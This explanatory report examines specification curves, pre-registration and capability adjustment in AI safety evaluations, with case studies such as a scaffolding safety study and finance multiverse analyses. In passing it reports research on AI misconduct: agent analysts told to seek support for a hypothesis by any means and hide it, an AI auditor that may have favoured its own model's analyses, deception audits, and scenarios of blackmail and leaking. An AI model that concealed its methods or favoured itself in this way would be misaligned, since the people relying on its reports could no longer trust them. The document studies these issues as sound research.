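Changing the metric would have been a poor safeguard, because every specification would have used the same seven models. On the 18 models, the four R-Judge metrics give correlations between −0.29 and +0.02, so the strong trade-off does not reappear under any of them. The specificity estimate still ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 when developers are left out one at a time.

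Like the trade-off, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU weakened with more models, from 0.85 on the first nine to 0.16 on 20. An analyst who stopped at nine would have concluded that specificity was largely a measure of capability and that adjusting for capability would remove most of the differences between models.

### What a complete curve would still need

The published estimates usually differ from the default analysis in only one choice, so most combinations of choices are missing. For example, the recall and F1 estimates above use only the 18-model panel, so a reader cannot tell whether they would weaken with more models, as those for balanced accuracy did.

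The largest gap is in the capability covariates, because all of the adjusted estimates above use the same composite of MMLU and GPQA. Wang and colleagues have both scores for each model, so they could repeat every analysis with either test alone. The choice could matter, because R-Judge's balanced accuracy correlates at +0.71 with MMLU but only +0.49 with GPQA. Adjusting for MMLU would remove about half of the variance in the models' balanced accuracy ranks, compared with about a quarter for GPQA. A broader index such as the ECI could also be used for the models it covers.

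A measure of skill as an agent would be even more valuable but is harder to find. Wang and colleagues tried a test of function calling, in which models must write correctly formatted requests to software tools. Among the six models tested, GPT-4o-mini came first and the two most capable models came last, apparently because the scoring was strict about format. Scores on the customer-service tasks already exist for 20 models and could be used instead, but task success may be a mediator, so it would need its own specification curve.

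The misalignment outcome also has several versions. Its blackmail and leaking scenarios correlate at only 0.54, so each should have its own set of estimates. Wang and colleagues tested whether R-Judge and InjecAgent predict misalignment safety better than they predict jailbreak safety. When they added a third scenario, in which the model can let someone die, the estimated difference rose only from 0.52 to 0.53, but the p-value fell from 0.068 to 0.048. They did not rely on the significant version because they had added the scenario after seeing the earlier results. A full curve would show both versions.

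The main results are all rank correlations, so a complete analysis would add a separate specification curve for regressions in points or logits. It would also need estimates that use one model per family, intervals that account for developers throughout, and a joint test if the panel could support one.

More models would help most, but rerunning the old tests would not be enough to extend the panel. Most of the 19 new models have scores only on the capability tests and the two safety outcomes, not on the four benchmarks. InjecAgent would probably add little for recent models. Li and colleagues gave 12 of them 50 attacks each in the harder of the benchmark's two settings, and ten resisted every attack, so their scores were identical.

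## What did a pre-registered specification curve show in a safety study?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examines whether models become less safe inside a scaffold, the software that controls what a model sees, how often it runs and what happens to its outputs. Gringras registered an analysis plan before collecting data, then computed two specification curves in which several choices vary together, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly changed one choice at a time.

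Gringras compares each model inside a scaffold with the same model called directly. Both sides of the comparison have the same underlying capability, so the finding is not capability-adjusted, and Gringras doesn't have to choose a capability index, estimate a slope or extrapolate to models outside the shared range. However, the design can't show whether one developer's models are safer than another's at equal capability. The scaffold can also change how well the model can do the task. For example, a scaffold that garbles a question can lower a truthfulness score without making the model less honest.

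Six models answered 2,617 questions: GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from four benchmarks:

- TruthfulQA has 817 questions on common misconceptions.
- BBQ has 800 questions on social bias.
- A sycophancy test has 500 questions in which the user states an opinion first.
- A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench has 500 prompts, and tests whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that look harmful.

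Each model answered every question in four ways. The direct version is a single call. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons for up to five rounds before answering. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the draft for unsafe, biased or false content, and the first copy revises it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, separate calls ("workers") answer the parts, and a final call combines their answers. This gives 6 × 4 × 2,617 = 62,808 answers, of which the October 2026 revision keeps 60,112.

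### Eighteen specifications and 384

The plan listed 29 kinds of analytic choice, covering scoring, regression, data, response cleaning and configuration. The primary curve varies three of them, the benchmarks (all four, all but sycophancy, or all but XSTest/OR-Bench), the models (all six, all but Opus, or all but DeepSeek), and the treatment of answers that the software could not parse (counted as unsafe or dropped), which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications. Each is a logistic regression that compares a scaffold with direct calls. An exploratory curve varies nine choices over five models and has 384 specifications, 128 of which leave out map-reduce by design.

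The map-reduce result is very stable across specifications. With all models and benchmarks pooled, map-reduce lowers the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points. All 18 primary specifications show a significant decrease, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73 and a median of 0.62. In the exploratory curve, 249 of the 256 specifications with map-reduce have an odds ratio below 1, and 233 (91%) show a significant decrease.

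The multi-agent result is not stable at all. The pooled change is −0.8 points, yet 74.2% of the exploratory specifications show a significant improvement. The effects on each benchmark, in percentage points, help to explain both results:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
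| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

### Why the map-reduce result was so stable

Almost all of the harm from map-reduce is on TruthfulQA and BBQ, and the primary curve never leaves out either one. Each of its two alternatives removes a benchmark on which map-reduce did no harm, which can only make the average drop larger. If the effects in the table are weighted by the number of answers, the drop is about 9 points without sycophancy and 11 without XSTest/OR-Bench, but it would be only about 2 without TruthfulQA. There may be good reasons for the options in the curve (XSTest/OR-Bench is the only part that needs a language model to grade it), but they were a weak test of the finding.

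The curve also can't show what caused the drop. TruthfulQA, BBQ and the sycophancy test are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually loses the options when it splits a question. Gringras recorded the workers' inputs in 150 map-reduce runs, half of which started from a question with visible options. Only 8 of the 423 inputs contained any options. In another experiment on 200 TruthfulQA and BBQ questions, giving the options back to the workers recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. Adding the options also changed the workers' instructions, so the recovery doesn't cleanly measure how much of the drop comes from losing the options.

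A specification curve reanalyses existing answers, so none of its specifications can change what the workers saw. All 256 exploratory specifications that include map-reduce could therefore show a drop that comes mostly from how one piece of software passes on a question.

### Which choices reverse the multi-agent result?

Gringras does not say which of the nine choices produce the improvement in the exploratory curve. The published breakdowns suggest that it comes from the choice of benchmarks and models.

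BBQ is the only benchmark on which the critic does much harm. Without it, the same weighted average rises from −0.8 to about +2.3 points. The primary curve always includes BBQ, and its three sets of benchmarks give decreases of 0.8 to 1.4 points.

The models differ just as much. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the critic raises Llama 4's safety rate by 4.5 points and lowers GPT-5.2's by 4.3 and Mistral's by 4.8. The primary curve sometimes leaves out Opus or DeepSeek, but never GPT-5.2 or Mistral. The exploratory curve has only five models, as did the registered plan before Mistral was added. If Mistral is the missing model, the average change on these benchmarks goes from about −0.9 points to almost exactly zero. A specification that also gave BBQ less weight would then probably show an improvement.

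This is an inference from averages, and other choices may contribute, such as how to score refusals or whether to use longer prompts. Sorting the 384 estimates by option would show whether they do.

The drop on BBQ is an average of two opposite effects. Half of the benchmark's passages do not contain enough information to answer the question, so the correct answer is "unknown". On these, the critic raises accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. On the other passages, which do contain the answer, accuracy falls from 84.9% to 67.9%. A likely reason is that a model told to look for bias names people less often, even when the passage gives the answer. In a separate experiment, strongly worded instructions to check for bias raised the share of "unknown" answers on passages that contain the answer from 9.4% to 31.6%.

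This makes the model slightly safer if "safe" means avoiding unfounded stereotypes on the ambiguous passages, but much less safe if it means answering questions about people correctly. These are different estimands, so the reversal in the exploratory curve may not reflect conflicting estimates of the same quantity.

Pooling the results also hides differences between benchmarks. The plan defined a change as practically negligible if its 90% confidence interval lay entirely within 2 points of zero. The pooled multi-agent effect passes this equivalence test, but the effect on each separate benchmark fails it, except on XSTest/OR-Bench. A developer who read only the pooled result could add a critic without knowing that it might lower the BBQ score by 7.6 points.

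### Thirteen verdicts changed with the standard errors

The first published plot of the primary curve used standard errors calculated as if all the answers were independent, although the same questions recur under every scaffold. The corrected plot groups the answers by question. The estimates stayed the same, but 13 of the 54 (three scaffolds in 18 specifications) changed from not significant to significant. Eleven of these were decreases in safety under ReAct or the multi-agent scaffold, and two were increases under ReAct. For these two scaffolds together, the number of significant estimates rose from 14 to 27 out of 36.

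Grouping related answers makes the result more certain here, because a question that is hard with the scaffold tends to be hard without it, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison. Grouping often makes results less certain, as with models from one developer. The 95% interval for the pooled multi-agent effect runs from −1.8 to +0.1 points if the answers are treated as independent and from −1.5 to −0.2 if they are grouped. The standard errors in the exploratory curve received the same correction, which may explain some of the rise in the share of specifications that were significant for the multi-agent scaffold, from 43.5% in March 2026 to 74.2%.

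Readers should therefore check how the standard errors were computed before interpreting a count of significant specifications. Grouping by question accounts only for uncertainty about which questions the benchmarks contain, not for uncertainty from testing just six models. Without Opus, the pooled effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are no longer significant, and the drop under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains highly significant.

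### What changed between March and October

In the earliest public version, dated 23 February 2026, Gringras already reported 62,808 observations. A version from March gives enough detail to compare with the October revision:

| Result | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored answers | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Map-reduce, pooled change | −7.3 points | −7.3 points |
| Multi-agent, pooled change | −0.6 points (p = 0.066) | −0.8 points (p = 0.017) |
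| Change in resistance to sycophancy | +2.1 to +2.5 points under every scaffold | +0.3, +2.1 and +0.4 points |
| Reliability of the models' average safety scores | 0.000 (interval 0 to 0.752) | 0.251 (interval 0 to 0.879) |
| BBQ, open-ended minus multiple-choice score | +16.2 points | +4.8 points |

For 2,000 of the 2,696 removed records, a service had answered the sycophancy questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. The map-reduce finding also held in the third of primary specifications that leave out sycophancy. But no one could have detected from the curve that the records were mislabeled.

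The reliability coefficient estimates how much of the variation in the models' average scores would persist with other scaffolds and benchmarks of the same kind, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In the revision, stable differences between models have an estimated standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, and the choice of scaffolds and benchmarks adds error of about 4.5 points. Before the exclusions, the coefficient is still zero. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark gives 0.58, and a method that can keep all six models gives 0.37.

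A coefficient of zero means only that the study found no stable safety ranking across benchmarks, and even the original interval reached 0.752. On the study's project page, Gringras took the original zero to mean that rankings "reverse completely". In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the early results, Gringras also called reporting benchmarks separately "a mathematical necessity", at least for the ones in this study. The revision claims only that four benchmarks can't show whether an overall safety score is useless or quite reliable. Separate reporting still seems sound, especially given the opposite effects on BBQ and TruthfulQA.

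Gringras found two other errors, both in a side test of commercial agent frameworks, only by reading the raw prompts and answers. The code that extracted the chosen letter accepted any isolated capital, so an answer beginning "I can determine that" counted as option I. This produced a 48-point gap between two frameworks, which fell to 15 points after the fix. The software also left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model could choose "unknown", and the resulting rate of 0% looked like strong evidence of bias.

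An extraction mistake affects every specification that uses the same extracted answers. Even when the extraction rule is correct, the choice of rule can change results more than the choices varied in the curve. Taking the last valid letter in a response instead of the first raised Llama 4's BBQ accuracy in one condition from 76.7% to 93.0%. The study kept the extraction rule fixed throughout.

Scoring refusals by keyword also proved unreliable. An early version of the study used keyword scoring, contrary to the plan, and the revision compares it with scoring by a language-model judge. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, one change for DeepSeek was −14.2 points by keyword and +3.6 by the judge. A curve that included both methods would have shown the disagreement, but only reading the responses could show which method was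 wrong.

### Departures from the plan

The March version lists the main differences between the registered plan and the study:

| Decision | Registered plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Specification curve | About 1,000–2,000 specifications, with 500 permutations | 18 primary and 384 exploratory specifications |
| Main regression | A separate random intercept for each question | This failed to converge; a simpler logistic regression replaced it |
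| Multi-agent scaffold | At most one round of revision | At most two |
| Response limit in scaffolds | 2,048 tokens | 1,024, through a configuration error |
| Models | Five | Six |

The permutations matter most for interpreting the curves, because without them there is no joint test. The study would have suited a joint test unusually well, because the researcher decides which answers come from a scaffold and every model answers every question both ways. Under the null hypothesis, the labels "direct" and "scaffold" are therefore interchangeable within each question. No comparable swap exists for safety methods that developers chose themselves.

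The limit on response length may also have affected the results. Scaffolds tend to produce longer answers, and a cut-off answer may be impossible to parse. For Opus, unparseable answers to the multiple-choice questions rose from 0.3% in direct calls to 5.7% under map-reduce. Opus's drop in safety is 14.7 points if these answers count as unsafe and 10.7 points if they are excluded.

Gringras says all of these departures were made before or during data collection, but the record of them was partly inaccurate. The March version said that the ReAct scaffold had no tools, whereas the revision describes the three simple tools named in the plan. The March version also said that the results did not depend on the change of regression, but according to the revision, there is no matching fit of the planned regression to compare with. A follow-up experiment reported as using fresh questions had in fact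 reused questions from the main study. The revision calls that experiment's results descriptive for other reasons. They include failed calls and unparseable answers, which the experiment's protocol excludes, and the registered tests were not applied.

Registration did not prevent any of these errors, but readers could find some of them more easily by comparing the 18 specifications with the 29 kinds of choice in the plan. Registration also made failed predictions harder to leave out. Gringras had predicted that the critic would make models refuse more harmless requests and that TruthfulQA scores would stay the same, and reported that neither happened.

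### From self-comparisons to capability-adjusted findings

The evaluation software was written mainly with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test, so small decisions about prompts or answer extraction could favour Opus. Leaving Opus out shows how much the pooled results depend on it, but not whether the software favours it. Replication with software built using another model would be a better check. Opus also judged some of its own answers, although the March version said it never did. The sample it used to check the main judge included 663 records of its own output, but agreement with that judge was about 95% with or without them.

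This conflict of interest would be a bigger problem in a capability-adjusted study. If the software gives Opus three extra points under every scaffold and in direct calls, the advantage cancels when Opus is compared with itself, but it remains when Opus is compared with other developers' models, even after adjusting for capability. The same is true of any advantage Opus gets from the sycophancy questions, which an earlier Claude model wrote.

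Response format causes a similar problem. In a separate experiment, five models answered 70 sycophancy questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Opus resisted the user's opinion less often than GPT-5.2 with multiple choice (42.1% versus 57.1%) but more often with open-ended answers (75.0% versus 60.0%). A language model graded the open-ended answers, so some of the change may come from the grading.

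The format shifts each model's score, but scaffolds can still be compared within a model if both are tested in the same format. When the two models are compared with each other, which one looks safer depends on the format. Adjusting for capability can hardly reconcile the two results, because each model's capability is the same in both formats. A capability-adjusted analysis of sycophancy would need a separate curve for each format, however many capability indexes it included.

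## Can a specification curve itself be made to flatter a result?

Gringras's primary curve never left out either of the benchmarks that produced the map-reduce result, so its 18 specifications had little chance of contradicting it. Nothing suggests that this was deliberate, but a reporter who wanted a finding to look robust could choose the options for that very reason. The usual argument that specification curves guard against flattering choices goes like this:

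1. Someone with an interest in the result chooses among defensible analyses that give different answers.
2. Readers see only the chosen analysis, so they can't allow for the choice.
3. A specification curve shows the results of all the defensible analyses.
4. The reporter therefore gains nothing by choosing.

The evidence for the first two premises is fairly good. The third is weak because whoever has a stake in the result usually also decides which analyses count as defensible.

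### Does an interest in the result change it?

Defensible analyses differ even when nobody has a stake in the answer. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a tolerance. According to the Max Planck Institute's *Same Data, Different Results*, experienced statisticians often disagreed too, and observational studies were less robust than experiments. Capability-adjusted comparisons of released models are observational, so they may also be less robust.

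The closest precedent in machine learning concerns fairness. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained 61,440 versions of a system that predicts whether low-income people in the US have public health insurance. They scored each version in 28 ways without changing its predictions. The evaluations combined two ways of grouping people by race, two rules about excluding certain racial groups, and seven test populations, such as everyone or only Los Angeles. The score was the larger of the gaps between racial groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate, from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (completely unfair).

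The best and worst of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart for 94.51% of the versions, and they covered the whole range from 0 to 1 for 5.80%. One version with a typical spread scored 0.638 under the main evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. Simson and colleagues call it "fairness hacking" when someone manipulates the result by picking a favorable evaluation.

An honest evaluator has less freedom than these figures suggest. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving out racial groups, and included the option because people do it in practice. Comparing the majority with everyone else also answers a different question from finding the widest gap between any two groups. The smallest group makes up about 0.01% of the training data, so some of the extreme scores probably come from a handful of people.

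*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) tested whether motives matter by assigning them to AI agents. Each agent received a data set, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, and made the other analytic choices itself. The three hypotheses concerned red cards for dark-skinned footballers, the effect of AI assistance on programmers' speed, and television news and political consistency. Four models each played five personas: a neutral analyst, a sceptic, a believer, an analyst told to search for the most supportive defensible specification, and one told to find support by any means and not disclose doing so.

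The agents produced 4,946 analyses, of which 3,303 passed a check by an AI auditor. The agents that searched hardest for support backed the hypothesis more often than the sceptics did, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. Sceptics and believers differed much less, so searching for support affected the conclusions more than expecting it did. Changing the model while keeping the persona fixed also shifted the conclusions considerably for football and programming.

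The auditor rejected more than half of the searchers' analyses and just over a fifth of the others. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own model's analyses and between 26% and 48% of those by the other three. Its own model's analyses may have been better, or the auditor may have been more lenient with them.

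### What readers see of the alternatives

Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues note in *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse* that selective reporting can inflate both effect sizes and the rate of false positives. Many articles report a few alternative analyses in a robustness table, but such tables can make a result look more robust than it is.

In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used AI agents to re-examine 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, which are events such as a new trading rule that affects some firms and not others. For each paper, one agent listed the analytic choices and another rated the options. The second agent also fixed the grid of specifications and the method for computing p-values before any agent estimated an alternative. The median grid had 192 specifications, and the whole study had 62,409.

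On average, only 25% of a claim's specifications had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. Part of the reason may be that the agents usually had to rebuild the data, and they reproduced 42% of the main estimates. That share averaged 41% for claims whose main estimate they reproduced and 14% for the rest.

Robustness tables usually change one choice at a time. Among the reproduced claims, the paper's own specification supported the claim in 81% of cases, compared with 64% when one choice was changed and 47% when three or more were. The papers also did not mention 42% of the choices that an agent considered most threatening to their claims. The agent picked these choices after seeing the results, so the authors could not always have known that the choices mattered.

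### Stuffing the curve

In the six-model example, three capability indexes give two estimates each, with a median of 3.8 points in favour of the safety method. Suppose the method's developer adds three near-copies of index B, each omitting a different minor benchmark. Each copy gives two estimates, one from its scores and one from its ranks, and both are about +10.

| Specifications | Number | Median | Estimates above zero |
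|---|---|---|---|
| Indexes A, B and C | 6 | 3.8 | 4 of 6 |
| The same plus three near-copies of B | 12 | 10 | 10 of 12 |
| The same plus three near-copies of C | 12 | 0 | 4 of 12 |

The copies add no information about the models or the method, yet they raise the median from 3.8 to 10, and two copies would have been enough to do so. A critic could use copies of C in the same way to argue that the method does nothing.

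Simonsohn and colleagues require specifications to be non-redundant, which rules out obvious copies. But real capability indexes share many benchmarks, so a developer could defend several overlapping ones as separate published measures. A joint test gives only limited protection against this. The curves from shuffled data contain the same copies, so repetition alone doesn't produce a low p-value, but the test result now depends mostly on index B.

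### Other ways to shape a curve

Leaving out an unwelcome option can make a specification curve flatter a result. Without index C, the remaining four estimates are all positive, with a median of 7. One of the finance papers, about a state law, shows how large this effect can be. The agents tried three estimators, and the claim held in 100% of the specifications with the first, 81% with the second and 2% with the third, or 61% overall. If each estimator accounts for a third of the specifications, dropping the third would raise the overall share to about 90%, and dropping the first would lower it to about 42%. The agents had excluded the paper's own method because of a flaw that all three estimators avoid, so it would be easy to defend using any two of them.

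Someone who wants to hide an effect can add many weak specifications. Del Giudice and Gangestad call the result an analytic "black hole", a multiverse so large that it hides real effects while looking exhaustive. Nettle, in *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, sees no interest in showing that hundreds of bad specifications lead to null results. Weak specifications don't seem to explain the low support for the finance claims. When Gao and Xiao kept only specifications whose options the agents had all rated valid, the average share was 23%, compared with 24% for all specifications of the same papers.

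In capability adjustment, weak specifications can also exaggerate an effect, because noisy indexes adjust too little for differences in capability. Adding the half-noise versions of A, B and C to the original six estimates would raise the median from 3.8 to 5. A developer whose treated models are more capable than the untreated ones therefore has a reason to include many poor capability measures. To hide a difference, it could instead use small panels, which make significant results rarer.

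Choosing the data before running the specifications can make a result look better. Suppose a seventh, untreated model scores 40 on every capability index and 70 on safety. When the panel includes this model and capability is entered as scored, the estimates are −0.6 for index A, +8 for B and −9.1 for C. If the developer never tests the model, they rise to +4, +10 and −2. Readers can't find the reason by comparing specifications, because the model is missing from the data.

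The same applies to the model that grades the safety test. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, audited three models for deception in simulated conversations, with 120 transcripts per model, and had each of the three judge all the transcripts. These are the percentages of transcripts that complied with the rules:

| Judge | GPT-5.5 under test | Opus 4.7 under test | Grok 4.3 under test |
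|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 is 18 points ahead of Opus 4.7 according to one judge and 17 points behind according to another. When the same judge scored GPT-5.5's transcripts repeatedly, the rate stayed between 81% and 83%, so chance variation in the judging is unlikely to explain the disagreement. A curve with a thousand capability adjustments but a single judge would leave out the choice that determines which model looks safer.

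Selective summary can also make a specification curve flatter a result. In the finance results, an average of 68% of a claim's specifications kept the published sign, which sounds like moderate support, while 25% kept both the sign and significance, which sounds like a failure.

### Can safeguards stop this?

Grouping specifications by choice prevents the crudest kind of stuffing. If the analyst first averages the two estimates for each index, the results are 3.8 for A, 10 for B and −1 for C. Their median is 3.8, however many copies of B the developer adds to B's group. But the result still depends on how the groups are defined. A seemingly neutral rule that merges all indexes correlated above 0.95 would combine A and C, which correlate at 0.97 across the six models, even though the method looks helpful under A and harmful under C. With B on its own, the midpoint between the two groups is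 then 5.7.

Explicit weights can be based on how well each index measures the relevant ability. A developer who gives B a weight of 60% and the others 20% each gets an average of about 6.6, while a critic who gives C the 60% gets about 2.2. The weights reduce the argument to three numbers that both sides have to defend, though they don't settle it. A preference is harder to hide in three weights than in a list of 2,000 specifications.

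A report could also give the worst defensible case, which is −2 here. Adding copies of B cannot raise it, but leaving out C raises it to +3.6. The worst case also tends to get worse by chance as the report includes more specifications. If twelve estimates had independent errors with a standard error of 4 and the true effect was +5, the lowest would average about −1.5. Real specifications share data, so their minimum would usually fall less, but a critic could still lower it by adding imprecise analyses. The worst case is most useful when reported with a confidence interval and an argument for that specification.

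Letting critics add specifications is the best remedy for omissions, since they are motivated to look for the missing index C. But they can also fill the curve with specifications that favor their own view. In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica Hullman (2026) describes a paper she wrote with Julia Rohrer and Andrew Gelman, and sees no reason to expect people to agree on a whole multiverse more easily than on one analysis. It may therefore be better to show the developer's curve and the critics' curve separately than to pool them. Readers could then see which options the two sides disagree about, and neither side could outweigh the other by adding more specifications.

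Publishing each model's scores makes most of these tricks easier to detect, because anyone can remove the copies, restore an omitted index or compute another summary. In finance, the agents found data or code for only 20 of the 324 papers. They reproduced 83% (15 of 18) of the main estimates they could check with these materials, compared with 39% of those they could check without them.

Outsiders cannot tell from model-level scores which models a developer tested and left out, or how another judge would have graded the same transcripts. To check the grading, they need the transcripts themselves. Developers may have good reasons to withhold some of them, such as harmful content or the need to keep test questions secret, but could let an independent evaluator regrade those privately.

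### What AI analysts change

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, report that AI agents capture much of the analytic variation among human researchers and make the paths explicit. An outside evaluator could therefore ask agents to propose the specifications instead of relying on the developer's list. Gao and Xiao go further by separating the agents' roles. The agent that rated the options and fixed the grid did not run it, and the agents that rebuilt the data were not allowed to estimate the treatment effect.

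This separation still depends on the agent's judgement. In 259 of the 324 papers, the agent excluded at least one option that the paper had used. Restoring those options raised the average support for the affected claims from 23% to 26%, so the exclusions made the papers look slightly worse. Gao and Xiao ran only one such agent, once per paper, so they do not know how much another agent's grid would have differed.

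Because curves are easy to produce, a developer who wants to flatter a result could ask an agent for fifty grids, compute all fifty curves and publish the most favourable one. Each specification in it might be defensible, and the plot would look just like an honest one. Simson and colleagues warn against a simpler version, in which someone searches a multiverse for the evaluation with the best fairness score. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data. That would reveal an instruction to search for support, but not the forty-nine discarded curves.

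### Who should bear the burden of proof?

The interested parties discussed so far mostly wanted to claim a benefit, but a company accused of selling an unsafe model gains from a wide curve, which lets it call the evidence inconclusive. If the scores of the six invented models measured harmful behaviour instead of safety, the same estimates would range from 2 points less harm to 10 points more. Some defensible analyses would show no increase in harm, but the curve as a whole would not show that the increase is zero or small.

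A curve can also look reassuring because every specification shares a mistake. Briggs, in *Critique Of Specification Curve Analysis*, quotes a study of red meat and mortality with 1,208 specifications. The median hazard ratio was 0.94 (below 1 means a lower death rate with more red meat), and 36% of the estimates were 1 or higher. The researchers kept a core set of covariates in every specification and varied others. If red meat does harm through one of those core covariates, all 1,208 estimates could be too low.

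The evidence needed to act on a possible hazard depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If missing a real hazard would be nine times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily, a delay is the better choice whenever the hazard is more than 10% likely. It would clearly be wrong to require nearly all specifications to show harm before acting, although the share that do is not the probability that the hazard is real.

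If any fragile sign of harm shifted the burden of proof to the developer, critics could search many outcomes until they found one, and AI analysts would make this easy. Critics should therefore have to disclose what they searched and show that the harm appears in at least one analysis they can defend as the best available, not just as a possible one.

Once they have done so, it seems fair to ask the developer for better evidence, because it can often get evidence that outsiders cannot. The developer knows which models it left out of the panel, and it can train two models that differ only in the disputed method, as the OpenAI researchers did for safe-completion training. If a full-scale comparison is too expensive, comparing a smaller pair of models would still avoid the choice between indexes A, B and C.

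## How could an evaluation report pre-register and present the analysis?

A developer can compute fifty specification curves and publish the most flattering one because outsiders do not know which curve it planned. Pre-registration makes this harder by putting a time-stamped plan on record before anyone knows the results. Two recent reporting standards for AI evaluations mention pre-registration, but neither gives guidance on capability adjustment.

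### What reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reports on dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. For full credit, a report must state which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether the evaluators registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. It must also state whether they chose their score thresholds before or after running the test.

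STREAM's checklist has no item on capability adjustment or sets of specifications. Its closest criterion is to report results under alternative testing conditions, such as weaker safeguards or different tools, but evaluators who ran no such tests can still get full credit by explaining why. The omission is understandable because STREAM concerns what a single model can do, while capability adjustment requires comparing many models.

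*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that collects published results for 5,816 models. The framework behind it includes pre-registration of an evaluation's design, and the platform has a field for a link to the plan. That field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Evaluators may have registered plans without supplying links to a new platform, so the empty fields don't prove that nobody registers evaluations (Gringras did). The paper's main text does not discuss capability adjustment or specification curves.

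The platform compares scores from different organisations. In 94 of the 181 groups with results from more than one organisation (52%), the scores differ by more than the platform's 5% threshold. An analyst who takes one model's MMLU score from its developer and another's from an independent leaderboard could add errors of that size to the capability covariate. A registered plan should therefore name the source of every capability score.

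### A template for experiments on AI agents

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a registration template for behavioural experiments on language models. Researchers fill in the exact model versions, the full prompts, the sampling settings and the rules for unusable answers. They name the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. If a language model grades the answers, they also specify its version and prompt. They then confirm that data collection has not begun.

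Vaccaro lists covariate adjustment among the choices researchers can exploit, because they can add or drop a covariate after seeing how it affects the result. For robustness checks, the template requires researchers to define the whole set of specifications in advance and report all of them. They can also register how they will summarise the set, such as with a specification curve or by reporting the worst case.

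To show how much the choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates move towards an irrelevant number, an effect called anchoring. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two outlier rules gave 2,430 specifications. The results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1, compared with a typical human range of 0.3 to 0.6. Part of this spread reflects differences between models, whose anchoring effects are separate estimands rather than estimates of the same quantity.

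Vaccaro argues that low cost makes pre-registration more necessary because it makes searching through specifications easy, while some researchers object that pre-registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. A researcher could still search first and then register the winning specification, so the template includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, which helps only if the researcher answers honestly.

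Safety and capability scores for existing models are often public, so an analyst may know roughly how the models compare before writing a plan for a capability-adjusted analysis. Confirming in the plan that "data collection has not begun" would then be true but misleading.

### Registering for models that do not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers settle the procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the confirmatory test on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Because that model did not exist when the procedure was registered, nobody can have tuned the procedure to it.

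They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the review task, a model labels each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so presumably none were written by AI. In the diet task, a model reads 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picks the day with fewer calories. No intervention took place between the days, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

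For each task they tried 11 configurations, which varied the prompt's wording and examples, the sampling settings, and whether the model received items one at a time or ten at a time. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

They first ran 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 25 March 2026 they registered the data, configurations, thresholds, exclusion rules and criteria for future models. Grok 4.20 came out six days later and became the confirmatory model. By the end of May, five more had followed: Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 from Anthropic, GPT 5.5 from OpenAI, Grok 4.3 from xAI and Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google.

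| Result | Review task | Diet task |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks on GPT 5.4, the last model before registration | 1 | 6 |
| Of these, still successful on Grok 4.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Hacks on any model with a usable successor | 23 | 44 |
| Of these, failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval for that share | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

The registered test therefore stopped six of seven hacks. The larger counts cover all 20 models, including those that came out before registration.

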